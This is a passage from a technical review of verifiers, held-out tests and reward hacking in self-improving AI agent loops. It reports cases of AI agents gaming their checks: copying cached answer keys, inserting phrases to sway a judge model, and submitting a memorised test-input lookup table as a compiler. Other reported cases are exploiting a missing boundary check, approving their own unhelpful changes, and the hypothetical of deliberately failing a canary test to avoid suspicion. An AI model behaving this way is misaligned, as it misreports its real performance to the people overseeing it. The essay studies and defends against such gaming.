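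### Heilbronn triangles

In the second geometry task, the agent places 11 points in an equilateral triangle. The score is the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three points, as a share of the equilateral triangle's area, so the agent has to spread the points out. The starting evaluator counted the points and checked that their coordinates were finite numbers, but it didn't check that the points were inside the equilateral triangle.

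In phase 0, the policy placed points far outside the triangle and got a local score of 0.0271 but an external score of 0. HASE then added a check based on barycentric coordinates, which express a point as a weighted mix of the triangle's corners. A negative weight means the point is outside the triangle.

Luo and colleagues compared two runs that both repaired the evaluator, one that kept training the policy and one that froze its weights. The frozen policy levelled off at a valid score of 0.0219, while the policy in training reached 0.0361, 65% higher. This suggests that training helped the policy find better solutions under the corrected rules, though only one run of each kind is shown. The comparison doesn't show that editing the evaluator was better than starting with a correct one.

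The policy also made surprisingly little use of the exploit. Without a boundary, an agent could raise the score without limit by moving the points further apart, but the policy's invalid solution scored lower than its later valid one. A policy that had fully learned the exploit might have been harder to retrain.

### What the HASE experiments leave open

Luo and colleagues themselves left the gaps in the starting evaluators, and each gap had a short, exact repair. The outside evaluator was also exact, which is possible in geometry because a few lines of code can check whether a circle crosses an edge. For these two tasks, using the exact checker from the start would have been simpler. HASE would be more useful if the outside check were too slow or expensive to run on every rollout.

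An imperfect outside evaluator would cause two problems. If both evaluators accepted the same bad solution, there would be no mismatch to trigger a repair. If the local evaluator were right and the outside one wrong, HASE would treat the disagreement as a fault in the local evaluator and reward the policy for copying the outside evaluator's error.

The choice of solutions to send out also matters, because a system that sent only those with high local scores would never find valid solutions that the local evaluator wrongly rejected.

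Luo and colleagues were more cautious when they used HASE to write small programs that predict share returns from past prices. The policy could edit its prompt and its view of earlier results, but they kept the financial evaluator fixed because they considered such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

### Cached answers and an impossible test

Most agent tasks have no exact checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running self-improving systems on such tasks, mostly reviews of contracts and compliance documents. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt, without changing any weights, and the loop kept the versions that scored best. For free-form answers, a judge model decided whether each answer contained what the test expected.

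In early runs, the agents could browse a folder that held cached results from earlier evaluations. They opened the files and copied the expected answers. On one set of contract tests, they scored 47 out of 47 this way, but only 32 out of 47 (68.1%) without the cached files and file tools. Across six sets of tests, the agents scored 100% with the cached answers and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

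Some of that difference may come from the agent losing access to tools rather than to answers. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a file the agent could no longer open.

A badly written test exposed the copying. To pass, the agent had to flag a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal compliance violation. No honest review would produce that answer, so an agent that passed had almost certainly seen the answer key. Wahi now plants impossible tests. Each test set needs only one, which can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers.

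An impossible test can't detect every kind of gaming. In another case, the optimiser found phrases that made the judge more likely to accept an explanation and instructed the agent to include them every time. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding violations. An agent could also deliberately fail the impossible test to avoid suspicion, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

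The answer key itself can be wrong. A data-processing error labelled some contract clauses as compliant although human reviewers had described them as violations. When the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. HASE could make the same mistake if it used this answer key as its outside evaluator.

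### Putting fixed checks above a model's opinion

Wahi's solution gives fixed checks more authority than a model. Each proposed edit goes through three stages:

1. Ordinary code rejects edits that break simple rules, for example by telling the agent to read files or changing the output format.
2. A reviewing model judges whether the edit is sensible and general. It can reject an edit, but it can't reverse a rejection by the code.
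3. The system applies the edit, runs the training tests again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

This order also saves money, because the code costs almost nothing to run, while a review takes around ten thousand tokens and a full test run takes tens of millions.

Over about 50 iterations, the system blocked or reversed 13 edits. Six of them had passed both the code checks and the model's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model could not predict an edit's effect from its text. Two other edits exceeded a limit of one new example, although the optimiser's instructions allowed three, so some of the 13 may have been harmless.

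The final stage is not fully independent, because on free-form tasks a judge model decides whether each test passes. An edit that made outputs more appealing to the judge without improving them would raise the pass rate, and the loop would keep it.

Fixed code can also cause the problem. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text with no scores in it, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. On average, these default scores were slightly closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been (an error of 0.92 instead of 0.96). The loop therefore promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

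All these systems used models from one family, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The work is most useful as a record of specific failures, since it can't show how common they are.

### Evidence from outside the agent's account

Even an honest and capable verifier may lack the information it needs. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied an agent that edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: a clear prompt to sign up, page size, the number of steps and text length.

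Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. In the first, the agent's own claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model read the files, the changes and its earlier verdicts, but could not access the simulator. In the third, the system kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. They tested each method in three runs of six changes. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

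| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| The stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, so 56% of the changes it accepted were unhelpful. The figure was 44% for the stronger model. The simulator's figure is zero by definition, because its results also determine which changes count as helpful.

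A control task suggests that the stronger model's problem was missing information. Success meant meeting five written requirements that anyone could check in the site's files, and this time the stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes. The agent approved everything, so its own verdicts were still wrong half the time.

The stronger model accepted only nine changes to the sign-up site. If those were independent, four failures in nine would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. Park and Choi also chose the simulator's formula, so the size of the effect depends on how often that formula penalises changes that look sensible.

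The simulator was also flawed. When the agent removed the step for confirming an email address, simulated sign-ups rose by 7. The stronger model had rejected this change because it would mostly add unverified accounts. The change counts as one of the three helpful ones that the model wrongly rejected, but many website owners would agree with the model.

Park and Choi also tested how much of the verifier's result the agent needs to see. When the agent saw only whether each change had passed, the site finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. Hiding the exact score might therefore reduce sign-ups only slightly. It would also make the verifier harder to exploit, because an agent with enough numerical feedback could work out the simulator's formula.

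Unlike many designers of isolated evaluators, Park and Choi tested whether the isolation worked. Before each run, the host computer fetched a secret string from the simulator's container. The check passed only if the agent then failed to fetch the string, even with the exact address. The system also searched the agent's output for the string after every change and never found it.

### Fixed code, a second model or a person

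| Check | Cost | What it can cover | Errors it may share with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Usually lowest, though large test suites are slow | Properties that somebody has specified exactly | Gaps in the tests or labels, repeated in every round |
| Second model | Thousands of tokens or more per review | Anything it can read | The same false beliefs and misleading evidence |
| Human approval | Highest, so practical for few decisions | Intentions that nobody has written down | Misleading summaries and diagnostics |

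Fixed code always applies the same rule, but it can still accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. When software tests err, they tend to accept wrong code. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from one benchmark, an attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

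If a verifier's errors are random, they mostly weaken the training signal, by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. For the two mathematics checkers, $J$ is about 0.90 and 0.50. Learning would be slower with the language model but would still go in the right direction.

Errors that the policy can trigger at will are much more harmful. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's real success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Consulting a perfect checker at every second training step prevented this kind of collapse, although the policy kept producing the trigger, but consulting it at every tenth step did not. HASE instead uses its outside evaluator to repair the faulty checker, so that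 later rewards are more accurate at every step.

When there is no exact checker, fixed code can still test for a property that every valid solution must have. In the share-prediction task, a program must not use future prices. Luo and colleagues ran each program on artificial market data, changed all the prices after a certain date and ran it again. If any prediction up to that date changed, the program had used future information, and they rejected it. The test doesn't measure how good the predictions are, but a persuasive explanation can't change its result.

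A second model can assess much more than rules can, but its accuracy before training may be a poor guide to how well it will resist hacking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers of mathematics were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack during training.

Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so ability may explain the gain just as well as diversity does. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

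Estimates of how often models share errors vary. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models are wrong. If overlap means the fraction of all errors that judges have in common, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by 5%, and two that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by 18%.

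Adding more judges doesn't remove a shared blind spot. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how reliable an answer is after several checks have all accepted it. If half of all answers are correct and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones, five independent checks would make an accepted answer 99.8% reliable. With a moderate correlation between the checks, the figure is 95.3%. If a share $s$ of wrong answers gets past every check, and a share $p$ of all answers is correct, then no number of checks can raise reliability above

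$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)s}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, the limit is 91%. Training could lower the limit, because a policy that learns to exploit the blind spot makes more of its errors there. If $s$ rose to 0.5, the limit would fall to 67%.

Better evidence may help more than another opinion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge helps most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. If the judge and the agent rely on the same outdated document, they can agree and both be wrong.

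The same problem applies to people, including the person who approves EvoTrainer's promotions using the trainer agent's own diagnostics. Experts' sense of whether a change is sensible isn't very reliable either. Park and Choi cite research on website experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured result or made it worse. A reviewer who sees randomly chosen rollouts and the verifier's results can make a better-informed decision than one who reads only the trainer agent's summary.

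People could review every change to the verifier, even though they can't review every rollout. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier will have to change. These changes should be much rarer than rollouts, and each one affects every later score, so reviewing them is a good use of limited time.

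## What held-out checks reveal and how they wear out

A separate verifier can still influence a loop that uses its results. HASE's outside evaluator, for example, helps decide which patches to accept. A held-out check is stricter because the loop has no access to its tests or results. If the visible score rises while the held-out score stays flat, the gain is suspect.

### Reading the gap between two scores

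A gap between visible and hidden scores proves little on its own, because the hidden tasks may be harder. Comparing gains is safer. Suppose an agent improves from 40% to 60% on visible tasks and from 30% to 32% on hidden ones. Difficulty can explain the initial gap of 10 points, but the gap has since grown by 18 points, to 28. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call the final gap the "inflation" of the score and its growth the "overstatement" of the gain.

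Growth can come from overfitting or from an exploit, and different checks tell them apart. The table gives the typical patterns.

| Explanation | Does the starting agent have the same gap? | Does the gain carry over to new tasks with the same scoring? | Does it survive better scoring of the same tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks are harder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent overfits the visible tasks | No | No | Often |
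| The agent exploits a general flaw | No | Yes | No |

Held-out tasks can't reveal an exploit that works on them as well, as the Git leak in EvoTrainer shows. The policy had never trained on the 77 test tasks, but their repositories exposed the reference patches too. More tasks from the same environment would only have confirmed the false score. To catch an exploit like this, a hidden check has to measure the work differently or remove the suspected shortcut.

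### Faster kernels that didn't speed up training

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhao and colleagues let agents improve code against a public score and kept a more realistic score private. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was a GPU kernel's speed in isolation and the private one was the speed of a full training program that used it, as in the later AIDE² study. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which asks for algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a few test cases and the private one from the full set.

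A result counted as a hack if the public score improved and the private score didn't. Three models from late 2025 each worked for 100 steps per task, with three trials of every set-up. Overall, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were hacks by this definition.

The definition is broad enough that it might count an honest improvement as a hack. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and the agent legitimately doubles its speed. Training then takes 99% as long as before, a gain so small that timing noise could hide it. On ALE-Bench, the paper equates hacking with overfitting to the public test cases.

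The problem also grew with more optimisation, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100 on KernelBench. The abstract describes these figures as the hacking rate, while the main text describes them as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a real one. The two measures are equal only if every task with a real gain also has a public gain. Under either description, the figure could rise without agents turning to cheating later on. If three-quarters of all speedups were false throughout, an increase from 35% to 77% in the share of tasks with any speedup would be enough to raise the rate from 26% to 58%.

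The researchers also tested "retrospection", in which the model looks for signs of hacking in its own history of edits and scores. If it finds any, a warning goes into its later prompts, but the score stays the same.

| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
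| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The 17-point drop with about 15 reviews in 100 steps may be partly luck, since there is no clear reason why that number would help when 10 or 20 don't. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense as a method, but it had the highest hacking rate on ALE-Bench.

### Hidden tests of the same program

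*SpecBench* reprints the kernel study as an appendix, but its own experiments measure the gap between results on visible tests of single features and results on hidden tests that combine those features. Its tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those above 25,000. The abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code, but the detailed results give 27 and apply it to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Size only weakly predicts the gap in any single run (R² = 0.21).

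Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, so weaker models had larger gaps almost entirely because they scored lower on the hidden tests. Further search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

In one run, the agent wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced the lookup table of memorised test inputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests.

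Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. There, the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests, which placed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

Some of the gap may not come from gaming the visible tests. *SpecBench* also reports results for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without any use of the benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on another test suite, which checks only valid programs. The paper treats this as a form of reward hacking against that suite. But nobody tuned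 the compiler to the visible tests, so its 14.5-point gap probably means that those tests leave out part of the specification, and an honest agent could have a gap too.

The comparison may overstate this compiler's performance, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used. If it passes all 150, it passes about 66% of the other 149.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests only minimally improved the detection of hacking on short programming problems, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. The agents could cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the test files, and a judge can see both in the code. A kernel that fails to speed up training, or database features that fail only in combination, would be much harder to spot by reading the code.

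### Choosing versions uses up the held-out set

Once a loop uses a held-out score to choose between versions, the winner's score is too high on average, even if no version cheats. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 35%, and each attempts 77 tasks eight times, as in EvoTrainer's software-repair tests. If all 616 rollouts are independent, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{616}} \approx 0.019$$

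or about 1.9 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The best-looking version therefore seems almost 3 points better than it is, and on new tasks it would on average fall back to 35%.

Real versions differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. For the best of $K$ candidates on a fresh set of tasks, Hu and Tang give an average overstatement equivalent to

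$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where $e$ is the noise in each candidate's score, $s$ is the spread in true quality and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). If the ten versions also differ in true quality by about 1.9 points, the winner looks 4.2 points better than the average version, and half of that lead is real.

Most loops reuse the same tasks every round, a case the formula doesn't cover. Hu and Tang studied it with small models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They then scored the results on 600 tasks that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between instructions, its final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the held-out tasks. With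 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

A reused score can rise even when nothing improves. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B started from an already good instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the loop's measured gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two benchmarks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Over whole runs, two stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. One rule required statistical significance, and the other required the winner to succeed on a second half of the tasks. Requiring significance lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one benchmark. Stricter rules may add little because a version with a lucky score is already hard to replace, since each challenger has to beat that score on the same tasks.

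The work covers only written instructions, and the models' weights stayed fixed. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a co-evolving loop because it alternates reinforcement learning with harness edits. It accepts only edits that raise the score on a set of validation tasks, then tests the version with the best validation score on separate tasks.

| Benchmark | Validation score, start to best | Test score, start to selected version | Test gain as a share of validation gain |
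|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 30.28% to 60.37% | 32.11% to 45.26% | 44% |
| AutomationBench | 53.08% to 81.42% | 50.26% to 75.19% | 88% |

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the validation gain exceeds the test gain by 17 points. This gap can arise without hacking. With only 53 validation questions, the score of an agent whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of 6.9 points. The loop compared 12 pairs of harnesses, producing 24 scores, and the highest-scoring of 24 equally good agents would score about 13 points above its true accuracy.

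The starting validation score of 30.28% is also odd. A single pass over the 53 validation questions can't produce it, but 33 correct answers on the 109 test questions would. If the score did come from the test questions, the validation questions may have been easier than the test questions from the start.

The test scores are still encouraging for joint training. The full system beat reinforcement learning alone by 6.43 points on OfficeQA, or about seven questions, and by 9.09 points on AutomationBench. Each comparison used one trained agent per method.

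### What this means for EvoTrainer

Chen and colleagues describe no test set for software repair other than the 77 tasks on which they compared versions, and they call those comparisons "validation".

The trainer agent's diagnostics probably used these tasks as well. Every dead-group percentage in the length-penalty experiments is a multiple of 1/77, such as 19.5% (15/77) and 27.3% (21/77). The policy never trained on the tasks, but the loop that designed its training apparently used detailed results from them, so the final score of 38.16% is in effect a validation score.

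The inflation is probably smaller than in the worked example, which gives every task the same 35% chance of success. In practice, an agent may solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, which makes its total score vary less. The published interval for EvoTrainer's lead over the human engineers implies a standard error of about 0.95 points for the difference, or 0.67 for each score if the two are independent and equally noisy. The best of eight equally good versions would then score about 1 point too high.

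A bias of 1 point, or even 3, can't explain the 7.97-point gain over the untrained model. Most of the 4.39-point lead over the human engineers should also be real, because selection inflates the score of their best recipe too. Small steps in the development record, such as the rise from 32.89% to 33.33%, mean very little.

This estimate accounts for lucky scores but not for recipes that happen to suit these 77 tasks. It also leaves out luck in training, since each version was trained only once. A lucky run produces a model that really is better, but the same recipe might not do so again. To check for both problems, the researchers could retrain the untrained model with each final recipe, using several seeds, and test the results once on new tasks.

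### Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks?

Research on harness evolution has often used the same benchmark to search for a harness and to report the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice by testing one evolution method, AHE, with three fixed-weight models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It compared AHE with repeated sampling using the original harness, giving each the same budget of five attempts per task.

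| Method | Average score without access to tests | Average score with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The 82.0% figure overstates how well a deployed agent would do, because the tests are used to pick out a successful attempt, and a deployed agent rarely has such tests. In the column without tests, the model has to choose among its own attempts, and sampling still did better than evolution.

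The researchers then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose one using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With two runs per task, a single rollout changes a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Still, the result makes a large general improvement unlikely for this method and benchmark.

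Harness evolution did much better in unfamiliar video games, where an agent has to work out the rules. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with harness evolution, compared with 43.3 when refining its play under a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. The agent adapted its harness to each game, and the researchers scored it on that same game. This is a fair test if the aim is to master one game, but it doesn't show that the harness would help with other games.

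Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, try to work out where such gains come from. They give the original harness as much compute as the evolved one uses, to see what extra compute alone would achieve. They also disable any shortcuts they find in the evolved harness and measure how far its score falls. In 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%.

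The clearest case is an evolved harness for ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, that reached 100% on the tasks used for the search without ever calling the language model. It had become an ordinary program with a built-in list of where objects such as tomatoes and soap usually are. For four of the five models tested, the evolved ALFWorld harness did no worse than the original on held-out tasks, even though the researchers attributed at least 93% of its gain to overfitting. The held-out tasks share the simulation's layouts and fixed phrases, so a program that relies on them can pass.

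This is a reason to be careful with HarnessX's large gain on the same benchmark, although Ding and colleagues didn't examine HarnessX. Their labels also involve judgement. An AI agent identifies the shortcuts and a person reviews them, but knowing where tomatoes are likely to be could count as useful knowledge for a household robot rather than a shortcut.

Validation scores in this field are often optimistic. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports that in 115 of 162 runs, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. According to the paper, the cause could be either overfitting or a difference between the two sets of tasks.

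### Keeping some tasks unseen

The simplest remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until the loop has finished. Its results must not lead to another round of changes, or it becomes another validation set. The starting agent should be tested on the same set, so that a difference in difficulty from earlier sets isn't mistaken for a gain or a loss.

Checking a gain on a sealed set can take relatively few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop's own search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many gains researchers hope to measure, so detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred tasks.

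When a loop needs repeated feedback, it helps to limit how much each answer reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by counting the possible sets of answers. If all the feedback so far fits into $k$ bits, the loop can have received at most $2^k$ different sets. The chance that its next version gets a misleading score is then at most $2^k$ times the chance for a version chosen in advance.

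For a version chosen in advance and tested once on each of 600 independent tasks, a standard bound puts the chance that its score is off by more than 10 points at about 0.0012%. Ten answers of "keep" or "reject" contain 10 bits, which multiplies that risk by at most 1,024, so the bound rises to only 1.3%. With 77 tasks, the bound is 43% before any feedback, which is too high to be useful. Exact scores weaken this guarantee much faster than yes-or-no answers.

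Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares a version's average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree. If they aren't, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The loop gets very little information about the held-out data as long as it isn't overfitting, so the number of queries it can safely make grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, though the number of times the method can detect overfitting grows only with the square of that size. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar method for public competitions, which updates a team's best score only when a new submission beats it by a clear margin.

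Experiments with harness editors support limiting feedback. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), the average gap between validation and held-out scores was 2.0 points when the editor could not see the questions, 2.9 when it could read records of the attempts, and 3.2 when it could also see images or video. Hand-written harnesses had no such gap. Editors that could see the questions also copied wording from them into the harness code more often than chance would predict.

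Fresh tasks avoid the problem of reuse. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of software-repair tasks. They developed harnesses on 110 training tasks and 50 validation tasks from releases up to February 2026, then tested them on 108 tasks from March and 107 from July. Most of the July tasks were in programming languages that the earlier sets didn't include. The best harness solved 42.3% of the March tasks and 37.7% of the July ones, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the strongest rivals. During development, the editing model had no access to the content of the validation tasks, but it received a list of which ones each edit had fixed or broken. This feedback contains far more than one bit per round, and the researchers acknowledge that their validation scores may be too high.

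EvoTrainer's software tasks also come from SWE-rebench, so later SWE-rebench releases could be used for a fresh test of EvoTrainer's final version. The test environment would still need a separate check, because new tasks would leak the answers, as the old ones did, if their Git history were left in place.
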